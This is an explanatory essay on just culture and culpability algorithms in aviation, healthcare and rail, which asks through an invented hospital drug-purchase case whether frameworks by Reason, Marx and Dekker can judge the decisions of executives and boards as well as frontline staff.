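# Just culture and restorative accountability for executives and boards

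## What is just culture, and whom was it written for?

Just culture is an approach to accidents and near misses that protects people from punishment for honest mistakes but still holds them to account for unacceptable conduct. Aviation developed it first, and hospitals, railways and shipping companies have since adopted it. In practice, an organisation writes down which conduct it will discipline and which it will treat as a lesson. A manager usually then decides which category each case belongs in, and the person under examination is usually a pilot, nurse, controller or technician. It is far less settled whether the approach can cover the manager's own decisions, or those of the chief executive and board of a hospital, an airline or an AI company.

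### Silence or amnesty

An organisation can learn from a near miss only if the people involved report it, and people who expect punishment tend not to. Lucian Leape, a professor at the Harvard School of Public Health, told the US Congress in the late 1990s that hospital reporting systems captured only 2 to 3 per cent of major errors. *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001), a guide to discipline in hospitals, repeats that testimony and reprints a US airline's 1996 policy that makes the reluctance easy to understand. Under the policy, an employee who made an error of judgement and admitted it within ten minutes still lost five days' pay, and was dismissed after a second mishap.

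Prosecutors can have the same effect from outside. In *Just culture*, Dekker (2008) cites a controllers' magazine article which said that incident reports fell by half after the Netherlands prosecuted air traffic controllers over a near miss. He also describes a 1995 crash near Palmerston North, New Zealand, that killed four people. The pilots survived and faced manslaughter charges. Investigators gave the cockpit voice recorder to the prosecutors, and other pilots began disabling the recorders on their own flights. These are single episodes, and Dekker reports the Dutch figure second-hand, but they fit his argument that the threat of prosecution deters people from reporting errors and does little to prevent errors.

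The obvious remedy is to promise not to punish anyone for making a report. Aviation authorities partly did this before anyone spoke of just culture. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, describes the US scheme, which NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who broke a rule and reported it within ten days escaped a fine or a suspended licence if the breach was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years. Reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 2,000. British Airways made its crews a similar promise, and their reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995. The number of events in the two most serious risk categories fell by two-thirds in two years.

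Reason, a British psychologist, took these figures as a sign that the formula worked. They are before-and-after counts with no comparison group. He also mentions a Swedish study in which workers made more suggestions under a reporting scheme, but accidents did not fall significantly. There is stronger evidence that protection increases reporting than that reporting alone improves safety.

None of these promises was unconditional, and Reason thought none should be. He called a "no-blame" culture "neither feasible nor desirable". A few unsafe acts are egregious (he lists substance abuse, reckless non-compliance and sabotage), and a blanket amnesty that covered them would lose the respect of the workforce and offend natural justice. Marx observed that every organisation he knew of, including those that claimed to be blame-free, would discipline someone for being reckless with the safety of others.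 So organisations have to draw a line somewhere, and staff have to know roughly where it is before they will report anything near it.

### From Reason to Dekker

The American Nurses Association's *Just Culture* credits Marx with the first use of the term, in 2001. Reason's chapter had used it four years earlier for one of the four components of a safety culture, alongside reporting, flexible and learning cultures. He used it to mean "an atmosphere of trust" in which people volunteer safety information and know what conduct their employer will not accept. Reason (2000) presented the idea to medical readers in *Human error*, published in the *BMJ*.

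Safety researchers distinguish people at the sharp end of an organisation, who are in direct contact with the hazard, such as anaesthetists and air traffic controllers, from those at the blunt end, whose decisions on money, staffing, design and rules shape that work. Reason held that most effective remedies for human error lie in the conditions under which people work, which makes them a matter for managers and regulators. He also warned that blaming the sharp end deflects blame from the organisation. Yet he designed his decision tree for judging blame around individual unsafe acts, and his chapter presents managers mostly as the people who will do the engineering.

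This division of roles is even clearer in Marx's paper, subtitled "A Primer for Health Care Executives". Marx, an engineer and lawyer, wrote it for executives, labour lawyers, union leaders and personnel specialists who must decide what to do with "an erring health care professional". His worked cases come from a blood transfusion service. A technologist forgets which units of blood she went to fetch. A phlebotomist labels her tubes at the nurses' station, against procedure, because the bedside light is annoying the patient. Another technologist forges a colleague's initials to avoid speaking to a supervisor she dislikes. The supervisor is the only manager in the three cases, and nobody examines how she handled the feud on her shift.

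In a later interview, PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx said that managers control both the system they design around their employees and the choices employees make within it. By then he sorted conduct into human error, at-risk behaviour (taking a shortcut without appreciating the danger) and recklessness. He wanted the response to depend on the choice and never on the harm. A surgeon who skips a safety check answers for skipping it. Marx called the harm to the patient "an organizational accountability", but did not say who in the organisation is accountable.

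Dekker, a safety scientist with a background in aviation, objected to looking for the line at all. He argued that people confer culpability on an act afterwards, in a particular language and for particular purposes, rather than finding it in the act itself. Who gets to draw the line therefore matters most. His best example is a British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after his operations and prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. The charge was one reading of the deaths. Other possible readings were that the country had no adequate way to bring foreign surgeons into local practice, that the hospital lacked quality control, that it gave him medical students in place of regular junior staff, and that politics starved hospitals outside the capital of resources. Each reading implies a different remedy, and most of the remedies require action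 from someone at the blunt end rather than from the surgeon.

This criticism led to a distinction between two versions of just culture. In the retributive version, those in charge ask which rule someone broke, how badly, and what that person deserves. In the restorative version, they ask who was hurt, what those people need, and who is obliged to provide it. Reason's and Marx's schemes are closer to the retributive version, although both men wanted less punishment than they found. In 2008 Dekker was still contrasting retribution with "forward-looking" accountability, in which someone takes on the job of fixing the problem. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), he spoke of restorative justice, in which the clinician meets the patient who was harmed. He described parents who lost their baby in a forceps delivery and asked what the hospital was doing for the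 obstetrician, who they thought must be in a bad way. He conceded that it is very hard to win the public over with such a story.

The third restorative question is the most relevant to executives because a person can owe repair without having touched the patient or broken a rule. The restorative version therefore at least leaves room to name a manager's obligation, though the people using it may not do so.

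### What the law says about "others"

European aviation turned the idea into law. A task force at EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates air traffic management in Europe, produced a definition that EU legislators then took up in two regulations, according to SKYbrary's *Just Culture in Day-to-Day Operations* (2022). The more important one, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), governs the reporting of "occurrences" in civil aviation, which are safety-related events that endanger or could endanger an aircraft or a person.

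Article 2(12) of the Regulation defines just culture as one that spares "front-line operators or other persons" from punishment for what they did, decided or failed to do, as long as it was "commensurate with their experience and training". The definition excludes gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. Secondary sources confuse this wording with EUROCONTROL's. HindSight (2018), EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, attributes the same definition to both the Regulation and a 2005 EUROCONTROL report. Dekker quotes a slightly different version from a 2006 EUROCONTROL report. The Just Culture Manifesto, EUROCONTROL's statement of principles for all industries, contains a third version and appears in HindSight's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023).

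| Text | People whom the definition protects |
|---|---|
| EUROCONTROL report of 2006, as Dekker quotes it | "front-line operators or others" |
| Regulation 376/2014, Article 2(12) | "front-line operators or other persons" |
| Just Culture Manifesto, in HindSight | "front-line operators and others" |

The differences between the three versions hardly matter, because all of them name front-line operators first and leave the rest of the class open. A lawyer could read the words that follow narrowly, as people whose work resembles that of front-line operators, or broadly, as anyone, including the chief executive, and Article 2 does not settle which reading is correct.

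The rest of the Regulation gives mixed evidence about whom just culture was written for. Article 4(6) lists the people who must report occurrences: pilots in command, people who design, build or maintain aircraft, those who sign them back into service, air traffic staff, ground handlers and a few more. An airport's safety manager would be covered, but the list does not mention chief executives, finance directors or board members. The preamble also refers to the need for "front-line aviation professionals" to report.

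On the other hand, Article 5 provides for voluntary reports from people outside that list, and for reports of hazards that have not yet caused an occurrence. Article 16 protects employees and contracted staff who make a report or are mentioned in one, whatever their rank. Suppose a controller reports that cuts to the night shift are dangerous and names the executive who ordered them. If the executive is an employee, the company may not act against her on the basis of that report, unless she was guilty of wilful misconduct or of a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk. The wording covers a non-executive director less clearly, because she is usually not an employee. On a broad reading, a clause that Parliament and Council wrote to encourage controllers to speak would, oddly, also protect the person they were speaking about.

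The protection is narrow, because it covers only what comes out of the reports. Article 16 does not protect an executive whose decision comes to light through a leaked minute, a police inquiry or a shareholder's lawsuit. The preamble gives analysts in the aviation authorities, who also make judgements at a desk, an assurance that it does not give company leaders. Recital 41 says that states should not bring proceedings against these analysts for decisions that look wrong in hindsight but were proportionate and appropriate on the information available at the time.

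The Regulation mostly refers to the blunt end as "the organisation". Article 13 requires each organisation to analyse its reports, take corrective action in good time and monitor whether the action works. Article 16(11) requires it to adopt internal just culture rules after consulting staff representatives. Neither provision identifies who in the organisation must make sure this happens.

Less formal texts apply just culture more widely. A European aviation declaration, available from the European Union Agency for Railways (2022), calls for it "at all levels" of an organisation, and EUROCONTROL's Manifesto addresses management as well as the front line. But the earlier focus on operational staff is still visible. In the same issue of HindSight, the foreword from ROMATSA, Romania's air navigation provider, sets out two principles for "everyone in the organisation" and then explains that ROMATSA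 began its definition from "operational and technical personnel".

### Two complaints

One complaint about just culture is that executives escape scrutiny because its tools are applied only to frontline acts. Dekker comes close to this complaint in his PSNet interview, where he warned that a just culture procedure can become an instrument of "powerful interests". He cited research by Terry von Thaden in US hospitals in which doctors typically found the outcomes just and nurses typically found them unjust, though this applies to executives only by analogy. He also argued, more directly, that a manager who has put in washbasins and reminded everyone of the rules is tempted to punish whoever still does not wash their hands and to stop asking about workload. Punishing the nurse then ends the inquiry before it reaches the manager. In PSNet's *Making Just Culture a Reality*, Fairview Health Services,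 a hospital group in Minnesota, said it had one culture at the point of care and a leadership culture that "judges the behavior of others".

The opposite complaint is that executives take the blame without the protections that staff enjoy. It gets very little space in the founding texts, and Dekker mentions it in a parenthesis. He writes that organisations create impossible conflicts between goals when they hold practitioners responsible for results without giving them the authority to act. Managers may sometimes have to answer for those conflicts, he adds, "but they too could have been the recipients" of similar ones. A hospital manager who cuts a shift to meet a budget that a ministry imposed is in something like the nurse's position. The hospital's just culture policy does not oblige a prosecutor or a newspaper to ask whether another competent manager would have made the same cut. The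 complaint is easy to dismiss because executives have lawyers, insurance and severance terms that few nurses can match, but these are not the same protection as a fair hearing about what one knew and could have done.

Both complaints can be true of the same person. A company's internal reviews of small accidents may never examine the chief executive's decision on staffing. After a catastrophe, outsiders may examine little else, and they already know how the decision turned out.

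## How does a culpability algorithm reach its verdict?

After an accident, many organisations with a just culture policy use a culpability algorithm to decide what to do about a particular nurse or technician. The algorithm is a decision tree that sorts the person's act into categories such as error, at-risk behaviour or recklessness, with a response for each. Reason published the best-known tree in 1997 as an alternative to the harsher approach in *Alidair v. Taylor* (1978), in which the English judge Lord Denning ruled that in some highly skilled and dangerous jobs, a single failure to meet the professional standard was enough to justify dismissal. Reason replied that everyone in such a job falls short sooner or later, so an employer who applied the ruling consistently would have to sack every pilot. He wanted managers to distinguish between failures mainly by what the person intended,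 a distinction he borrowed from criminal law.

### Reason's tree

An accident usually involves several unsafe acts, often by different people, and the assessor takes each one through the decision tree separately.

The assessor first asks whether the person intended the action and, if so, whether they also intended its consequences. If they intended both, the case is sabotage or something like it and is probably a matter for the courts. Everyone else continues through the decision tree. Some of them acted unintentionally, for example by pressing the wrong switch (a slip), while others intended the action but not the result. Dekker doubts that asking about intent settles much, because few people in safety-critical work intend harm and intent is hard to prove.

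The next test is whether the person was impaired by alcohol or drugs. Someone who took an unauthorised substance for a medical condition gets a milder verdict than someone who took it for pleasure. Reason's example is a Boeing 747 co-pilot who was treating himself for a tapeworm with drugs that cause drowsiness and nausea. During a descent towards Nairobi in 1975, he misheard an instruction and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the airfield. The plane came out of cloud little more than 200 feet above the ground, and the captain reacted in time.

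If there was no impairment, the assessor asks whether the person knowingly broke safe operating procedures. If so, the assessor asks whether those procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. If they were, the verdict is a possible reckless violation; otherwise it is a system-induced violation, and the fault lies more with the organisation. For slips, the assessor asks what the person was doing at the time, because someone already breaking a procedure is more likely to make an error and more likely to cause harm by it. Dekker objects to the word "violation" because it implies that the rule was right and the worker wrong, when people at work adapt written rules all the time to cope with shortages of time and information. Reason partly anticipated this objection. He accepted that some violations are necessary to get the job done, and suggested that a "jury" of the person's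 peers might judge whether the procedure suited the situation.

The substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston, applies to people who did not knowingly break a rule. The assessor asks whether a comparable, competent person in the same situation, with events unfolding as they did at the time, would have done the same thing. If so, blame is inappropriate. If not, the assessor must still look for deficiencies in training, selection or experience before calling the error negligent. In Reason's view, the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster fails the test, because a properly trained colleague would have wired the signal box correctly. But he was largely self-taught and poorly supervised, so the verdict is a system-induced error.

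If the person passes the substitution test, the final question is whether they have a history of unsafe acts. A history does not make this act more culpable. Some people are more absent-minded than others, and Reason suggests that they may need retraining or a different job.

| Route through the tree | Verdict | Reason's view |
|---|---|---|
| Intended both the act and its consequences | Sabotage or malevolent damage | Unacceptable |
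| Took an unauthorised substance without a medical reason | Substance abuse without mitigation | Unacceptable |
| Took it because of a medical condition | Substance abuse with mitigation | Grey area |
| Knowingly broke sound, workable procedures | Possible reckless violation | Grey area |
| Knowingly broke missing, unworkable or wrong procedures | System-induced violation | Grey area |
| Failed the substitution test, with no deficiency in training, selection or experience | Possible negligent error | Grey area |
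| Failed the substitution test, with such a deficiency | System-induced error | Blameless |
| Passed the substitution test, with a history of unsafe acts | Blameless error, but training or counselling needed | Blameless |
| Passed the substitution test, with no such history | Blameless error | Blameless |

Reason estimated from experience that 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless. He left system-induced violations in the grey area, which is slightly odd because he thought the problem there lay mainly with the system. As a result, a worker who breaks an unworkable rule gets less protection than one who makes an error because of poor training.

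He declined to recommend particular sanctions. His summary of the psychology suggests that delayed punishment generally fails to improve behaviour and breeds resentment. This is a problem for any disciplinary process, because an investigation always delays punishment. He still favoured severe sanctions for the few egregious offenders, partly because their colleagues are most likely to get hurt.

### Marx's three categories

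The University of Maryland Medical System (2020), a US hospital group, combines Marx's three categories with Reason's questions in a one-page chart. The manager's response depends on the category. Human error is not a conscious decision, and the manager consoles the person. At-risk behaviour is a conscious choice by someone who mistakenly believed the risk was low or justified, and the manager coaches them. Recklessness is consciously disregarding a risk that the person knew was substantial and unjustifiable, and the manager considers remedial or corrective action.

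The two schemes can disagree about the same act. For example, a nurse might not check a second form of identification because she knows the patient. In Reason's tree she has knowingly broken a procedure, so the verdict depends on the quality of the rule. If the procedure was workable, the verdict is a possible reckless violation. Marx focuses on what the nurse believed about the danger and treats this as a standard example of at-risk behaviour, which calls for coaching. He told PSNet that nurse managers see at-risk behaviour as the biggest contributor to harm, so the disagreement affects a large class of cases.

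Marx's categories also depend on what the employer tolerates. Asked about surgeons who skip the "time out", a pause before an operation to prevent mistakes such as operating on the wrong site, he answered that a hospital could declare this reckless, but only if it then acted on every breach. If it ignored breaches, the same omission would become at-risk behaviour again. He gave hand hygiene as an example. Everyone would call a surgeon reckless for not scrubbing before an operation, but doctors on their rounds clean their hands about half as often as they should, and nobody disciplines them. This is realistic about how norms work, but a surgeon in a lax hospital gets a milder verdict than one in a strict hospital for making the same choice.

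### The NHS guide and its replacement

In the English health service, Reason's work became the basis of an "incident decision tree" and then of NHS England's *A just culture guide*, which dates from 2018. The guide consisted of five tests:

1. Deliberate harm: an intention to cause harm could lead to suspension, disciplinary proceedings and referral to the police.
2. Health: signs of substance abuse or illness sent the case to the relevant workplace policy.
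3. Foresight: the manager asked whether an accepted protocol applied, whether it was workable and in routine use, and whether the person knowingly departed from it. If any answer was no, action against the individual was unlikely to be appropriate.
4. Substitution: the same advice applied if peers would have behaved in the same way, if the person had missed training that their peers received, or if senior colleagues had failed to supervise.
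5. Mitigating circumstances: only someone with no significant mitigation faced management action, which ranged from training to disciplinary proceedings.

NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) replaced the guide, according to the Academy for Healthcare Science's *NHS England launch "Being Fair" tool for fair responses to safety incidents* and the Social Partnership Forum's *creating just and learning culture*. In June 2026, NHS England's page for the old guide was still online and did not mention the replacement.

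The new tool makes it harder to begin examining an individual. NHS England allows its use only when an investigation of the wider system is under way or complete and has raised concerns about someone's conduct or fitness to practise. A member of the patient safety team and a member of the workforce team must use it together. They consider the three restorative questions before applying the tests. The substitution test is now the first test and the deliberate harm test the third, so that the assessors compare the person with their peers before asking whether that person meant to cause harm.

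The revision also removed a protection, perhaps unintentionally. Consider a well-trained, properly supervised nurse who makes a slip that her peers would not have made, against a workable protocol. She would have left the old guide at the foresight test because she had not knowingly departed from the protocol. The new foresight test has no question about knowledge. If she was not reckless or unwell and there were no significant mitigating circumstances, she reaches the end of the tool, where the options include disciplinary action. The stricter conditions for opening a case may mean that few such nurses get that far.

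### The wrong vial

Dekker describes an anaesthetist who kept two vials side by side in a drawer, both with yellow labels and yellow caps. One held a drug that paralyses the patient and the other a drug that reverses the paralysis. He gave the paralysing drug at the start of an operation. Towards the end, when he meant to reverse the paralysis, he picked up the wrong vial and gave more of the paralysing drug. The patient came to no harm. When he told his colleagues, he found that they had made the same slip and knew of the danger, but none of them had spoken out.

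The anaesthetist did not intend the action, so it counts as a slip in Reason's tree. Dekker's account does not suggest drugs or alcohol, or mention a broken procedure. The verdict could change if, for example, the hospital required staff to read each label aloud and the anaesthetist had knowingly skipped that step. He passes the substitution test because his colleagues had done the same thing. Unless he has a history of unsafe acts, the verdict is blameless error.

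The other schemes lead to much the same result. Marx would console him. Under the old NHS guide, his assessment would end at the foresight test because he did not knowingly depart from a protocol. Managers would probably never use the new tool, since a slip that his colleagues also make raises no concern about his conduct. If they did use it, the assessment would end at the first question.

A manager who stopped at the verdict on the individual would leave the vials in the drawer. The University of Maryland Medical System tells its managers to assess system failure as well, whether that verdict is error, at-risk behaviour or recklessness. It also ranks remedies by strength, with training and double-checks among the weakest and the elimination of look-alike products in the middle group. The colleagues' identical slips, which clear the anaesthetist, also show that the department had a known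 hazard, but Reason's tree has no question about who chose the packaging, who arranged the drawer or why nobody spoke up. Someone would have to identify each of those as a separate unsafe act and go through the tree again.

### What the trees do well

None of Reason's questions is about how much harm the act caused. If the patient had died, the answers about the anaesthetist and the verdict would have been the same. This is an improvement over ordinary practice. Marx described hospitals that followed the principle of "no harm, no foul", where managers pursued the last person to touch an injured patient but ignored the same conduct when nobody was hurt.

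The outcome still influences who faces the algorithm's questions. Reason assumed that the act under review had contributed to an accident or a serious near miss. If a hundred nurses skip the same check, a manager examines the conduct of the one whose patient is harmed. Marx's rule that the response should not depend on the harm works only if managers look for reckless choices before an accident.

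The trees also require the assessor to consider the system before reaching a harsh verdict on an error or a broken rule. In Reason's version, the assessor cannot call a violation reckless without first finding that the organisation's procedures were workable, or call an error negligent without looking for deficiencies in its training and selection. Dekker cautions that what looks like a deficiency from one angle can look normal, or even above the industry standard, from another. An assessor who shares the organisation's assumptions may therefore look for deficiencies and find none.

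### How far assessors agree

The old NHS guide was meant to provide "consistent, constructive and fair evaluation", and a decision tree is supposed to make the verdict depend less on who is judging. But the available evidence suggests that people's verdicts differ considerably.

In *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, Cromie presents research on aviation maintenance staff that he and Bott published in *Safety Science* in 2016. In one scenario, George, a junior technician, used an unapproved tool and damaged a part, at a cost of $200,000. Respondents had five options, from no discipline to dismissal. A fuller version adds that the company stocked only one of the correct tools, that George would have had to wait an hour for it, and that senior colleagues often used the unapproved one. As his manager left for a safety board meeting, he told George that the job had better be done by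 the time he got back. That morning George had also received a letter from his doctor about further tests on a lump on his head.

Cromie concluded that staff at the company reasoned in line with just culture, but that their starting level of discipline varied with site, region, role and experience. North Americans were more punitive than Europeans, newer employees more than long-serving ones, and operational staff more than managers. His slides show the direction of these differences but not their size, and they cover only one company.

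George's case also shows how a decision tree can leave room for disagreement. He knowingly broke a procedure, so the verdict depends on whether the procedure was workable. Two assessors could agree on all the facts and still judge this differently. One who thinks an hour's wait is reasonable would find a possible reckless violation, while one who gives more weight to the manager's parting words would find a system-induced violation.

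*Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture* provides firmer numbers on how people apply Marx's three categories. The researchers showed 449 health professionals, managers and members of the public videos of incidents in primary care, hospitals and nursing homes, and asked them to classify the behaviour as honest error, at-risk or reckless. Their answers matched the researchers' classification 48.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Of 2,976 possible classifications, 366 could not be analysed within the three categories.

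The low figure partly reflects the study's design. The researchers recruited a convenience sample that included people with no clinical background, and they compared participants' answers with their own, which were also judgements. This study and Cromie's scenarios test the judgements a tree depends on, but neither reproduces a trained panel working through a tree with an investigation report. Such a panel could do better or worse.

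Assessors may also apply different standards to different professions. Marx used paired scenarios in which either a nurse or a doctor neglected hand hygiene, and found that hospital staff held "radically different views" of how each should be held accountable. Although none of the questions in Reason's tree mention rank, it can still influence an assessor's judgment of what is reasonable.

Some of the inconsistency comes from the wording of the trees. Johnston's substitution test is whether another person would probably have behaved differently. Later in the same chapter, Reason asks whether a comparable person could make the same error, or already has. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, also uses "could" in its chart. The University of Maryland Medical System asks whether a reasonable peer, "acting sensibly", would behave in the same way. These are different tests. If one anaesthetist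 in twenty would pick up the wrong vial on a given day, a colleague could make the slip but probably would not. An anaesthetist who made it would therefore fail Johnston's test, read literally, but pass Reason's later one. If he failed and his training was sound, the tree would lead to a possible negligent error.

Cromie argues more broadly that culpability is a social process, and that the tree comes late in it. Someone first has to treat an incident as potentially culpable, gather information and decide how to present it to the people who will judge. He illustrates this with the 2013 train crash near Santiago de Compostela in Spain. The driver was travelling at twice the speed limit while on his mobile phone, and had reportedly boasted of high speeds in the past. Within four days he faced 79 counts of homicide. But the speeds he had boasted of were normal and permitted on high-speed sections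 of track. The railway's own inspector had made the calls that distracted him, and the last one had lasted long enough for the train to travel more than 5.5 kilometres. The driver said he had lost concentration and was unsure where he was. An assessor who knew only about the speeding, the phone use and the boasts would probably find a reckless violation, while one who also knew the rest might find a slip that many drivers could have made. The rail infrastructure company, Adif, had not installed technology to limit the train's speed at that point, and its safety director did not face charges until 2017.

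## Why do the algorithms fit frontline acts but not executive decisions?

An assessor using Reason's tree would clear the anaesthetist who picked up the wrong vial, but would never ask who bought two drugs in almost identical packaging. Dekker does not say how the vials came to be there, so the purchase described next is invented so that the tree can be applied to an executive decision.

### An invented purchase

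Suppose a hospital group stocks the two drugs in packaging that nobody could confuse. Its chief operating officer has to find savings, and a new supplier offers both drugs for £200,000 a year less, each with a yellow label and a yellow cap. The chief pharmacist warns her by letter that someone will eventually mix them up. She reads it, sends a notice to all anaesthetists and signs the contract. Three years later an anaesthetist makes the slip that Dekker describes, and this time the patient dies.

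Reason's method allows an assessor to treat the purchase as a separate unsafe act. The assessor must then decide whether the executive intended the act and its consequences. She intended the purchase and the saving, but not the death. She accepted a higher risk of a death in exchange for the saving, and at this point the decision tree has no branch for a harm that someone foresaw and accepted but did not want. Cooper (2023), in *Just cultures*, observes that verdicts under the common models depend almost entirely on intention. On a ward, intention separates slips from shortcuts. Executive decisions are nearly all deliberate and hardly any aim at harm, so testing for intention puts almost all of them in the same group.

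The question about drugs and alcohol is irrelevant here. For an executive, the nearest equivalent may be a bonus that depends on the saving, but the tree has no question about pay.

She also didn't break a rule. The group's purchasing procedure let the pharmacist comment but gave him no veto, and she had approved that procedure herself. When a nurse breaks a bad procedure, its defects count in her favour. The executive benefits because the bad procedure gave her no rule to break, even though she was the one who should have improved it. The tree works better when an outsider has written the rule. If a regulator had banned matching caps on these drugs and she had ignored the ban, an assessor could easily call the purchase a possible reckless violation. But many decisions about budgets, staffing and suppliers break no rule of that kind.

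Her verdict therefore depends on the substitution test. *Just Culture – from aspiration to reality* (Baines, 2009) presents an aviation version of the tree in which the review team puts the test to at least three of the person's peers. Her peers are the operating officers of other hospital groups, who also have savings targets. If all three say they would have signed, she passes. She has no history of unsafe acts, because nobody records purchases as unsafe acts, so the verdict is "blameless error", even though she did exactly what she meant to do.

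The substitution test gives different information about a slip and a decision. If several competent anaesthetists have picked up the same wrong vial, it is reasonable to conclude that trying harder would not reliably prevent the error. If several executives would have signed the same contract, that shows only that the trade-off is common, and each of them could still have declined. If every executive in an industry bought the cheap vials, the test would clear them all.

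An assessor could make the test stricter by asking what a prudent executive would have done after receiving the pharmacist's letter. But the verdict would then depend on the assessor's idea of prudence, with no check from the executive's peers.

### Counting the risk

Marx's categories fit the purchase better, because conduct can be reckless in his sense without breaking a rule. The executive had read the warning, so she was conscious of the risk. His definition also requires the risk to be substantial and unjustifiable, which is harder to judge.

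Suppose the new vials lead to one mix-up in every 50,000 operations, and the group performs 60,000 operations a year. For an anaesthetist on a given day, the risk is negligible. The executive's decision covers 180,000 operations over three years, so the expected number of mix-ups is 3.6. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 97 per cent. The assessor's estimate of the risk therefore depends on whether they count by operation or by decision. Marx's worked cases each involved a single act by one employee, for which the two counts are the same.

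Whether the risk was justifiable depends on what the hospital did with the £200,000. If the money paid for nurses on an understaffed ward, the decision may have prevented more deaths than it caused. And if the executive believed her notice would deal with the danger, her conduct was at-risk behaviour. Marx prescribes coaching for that, and her coach would probably be the chief executive who gave her the savings target.

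Reason later added a foresight test, which appears in *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry and government initiative. The assessor asks whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as likely to increase the chance of a safety-critical error. The examples, which include clowning around, working while exhausted after a double shift and using equipment known to be substandard, mostly concern errors that the person might make themselves. If the test also covered other people's errors, the executive would fail it, because the pharmacist had told her what would happen, but so would nearly every manager who has knowingly approved a thinly staffed night shift. Running a hospital involves accepting some risks to pay for reducing others, so a usable test would have to weigh those risks against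 each other.

The example is also simpler than most real decisions because one person signed. In a more realistic version, a purchasing consortium negotiates the price, a finance committee recommends the contract, the board sets the savings target and the anaesthetics department keeps both vials in one drawer. In *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart*, written for the British rail infrastructure company Network Rail, Parlett (2013) tells assessors to work through the flowchart separately for each employee. This is fair to each person, but it could clear all of them because the consortium did not know about the drawer, the board had never heard of the vials, and the department did not choose the packaging. The executive may also have left for another company by the time the patient dies, and the flowchart is for employees.

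### Who would judge her?

Someone would first have to decide to examine the purchase. Metro, a passenger rail operator, intends its *Enhancing Safe Behaviour Model* (2019) "mainly for use by line supervisors and managers". Parlett's flowchart is for line managers, investigation teams and independent review panels. According to PSNet, Fairview, the Minnesota hospital group, sent 350 people to an eight-hour session with Marx to learn the algorithms. It held no just culture sessions for front-line staff, who learned the concepts during orientation and unit training. People trained to use the algorithms are well placed to judge a nurse, but in the invented hospital group most of them would report, directly or indirectly, to the executive.

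Dekker told PSNet that the categories are the easy part, and that no written guidance prepares a hospital to decide which one a case belongs in. He attributed the algorithms' popularity to a shift in liability. Safety experts had taught for about 20 years that human error is an organisational problem, which moved liability onto organisations and gave them a reason to move some of it back onto staff. On this account, the people who decide whether a death was the nurse's fault or the hospital's are not neutral, even if they are honest.

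Dekker found the same conflict of interest in countries that put an aviation prosecutor inside the regulator. The prosecutor understands flying, but the regulator may have contributed to the incident through poor oversight, and prosecuting a pilot would draw attention away from that. The only safeguards Dekker could suggest were the regulator's self-restraint and perhaps an appeal to a higher court.

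A senior team reviewing the death in the invented case would have a similar conflict. It could protect itself by consoling the anaesthetist, reminding everyone to read labels and closing the file. A lenient verdict on him can end the inquiry before it reaches the executive, just as a severe one can.

Dekker's remedy is to draw the panel from different levels of the hierarchy. If the case concerns a surgeon, he wants a theatre nurse on the panel because she sees the operating room differently. By the same logic, a panel judging the executive's purchase should include a pharmacist and an anaesthetist. But they work for the executive and may want a promotion or a new machine from her next year. The board could judge her instead, but in the fuller account the board set the savings target.

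A regulator or court would usually have no stake in the contract. Dekker is sceptical of this solution as well, because he doubts that courts get closer to the truth than anyone else. Fear of prosecution would also affect executives differently from pilots, because it would threaten the written record. An executive who expects a judge to read the pharmacist's letter may prefer pharmacists to raise concerns by telephone instead of in writing.

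Some bodies want a method that everyone in the organisation can accept. For example, employers' and staff organisations in air traffic management jointly produced ATM Partners for Just Culture's *Just Culture Toolbox*. The partners want a just culture policy to address staff at all levels, and they warn that a one-sided judgement of someone's performance can have "devastating consequences for reporting and safety". Controllers could reasonably object to a method that managers apply to them but nobody applies to managers, and executives could make a similar objection to a method that only prosecutors apply to them.

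### Room to choose

Dekker's idea of a "discretionary space" may be more useful for understanding executives than the tree is, although he applies it to the sharp end. He argues that people who work directly with patients or dangerous technology nearly always have such a space, a part of the job that no rule or redesign can fully cover. Surgeons and flight crews make difficult calls there with little guidance, and he thinks they bear responsibility for those calls and would not want to lose that responsibility. He asks organisations to be clear about where the space begins and ends.

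If people are more responsible when they have more choice, an executive may be more responsible than an anaesthetist. The executive had weeks, a written warning and several alternatives, such as keeping the old supplier, buying one of the drugs elsewhere or paying for separate storage, while the anaesthetist had only a moment in the middle of an operation.

Dekker objects to responsibility without authority, but it does not follow that people with more authority are more accountable. That conclusion also requires a premise he does not supply, that people are accountable for rejecting safer options they had. Just culture already relies on a similar premise when it treats a reckless choice more severely than a slip.

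The usual case against punishment is also weaker for the executive. The Global Aviation Information Network quotes two legal scholars, Robinson and Grall, who say that a merely negligent person is unaware of the danger and so arguably cannot be deterred, but the executive was aware of it. Baines wants review teams to ask what safety value a punishment would have. Punishing the anaesthetist would probably have none. Punishing the executive might make the next one take such a letter more seriously, or it might only teach her to avoid receiving one.

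Executives can reply that owners, funders and competitors limit their choices more than outsiders think. This is often true, but how much it excuses them depends on the constraint.

A funder usually sets only the total budget, so if a health ministry cuts the group's budget by 3 per cent, the executive still chooses where the cut falls. She can blame the ministry for the vials only if every other saving would have been at least as dangerous. That may be true in a hospital that has been cutting costs for ten years.

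An owner may insist that an executive make a particular saving and threaten to replace her. Frontline workers face similar pressure, and the standard for them is clear. When workers cannot follow a procedure, Metro has managers coach them to speak up and stop the job until they can do it safely. Vietnam Airlines' *Summary of consequences of safety behaviour* prescribes similar coaching, plus mild disciplinary action, for employees who carried on regardless. The equivalent of speaking up for an executive would be to tell the owner in writing that she cannot meet the target safely. An owner who then insists takes on much of the responsibility. If she instead says nothing and signs, she has carried on regardless, as a mechanic would have to do to be disciplined at Vietnam Airlines.

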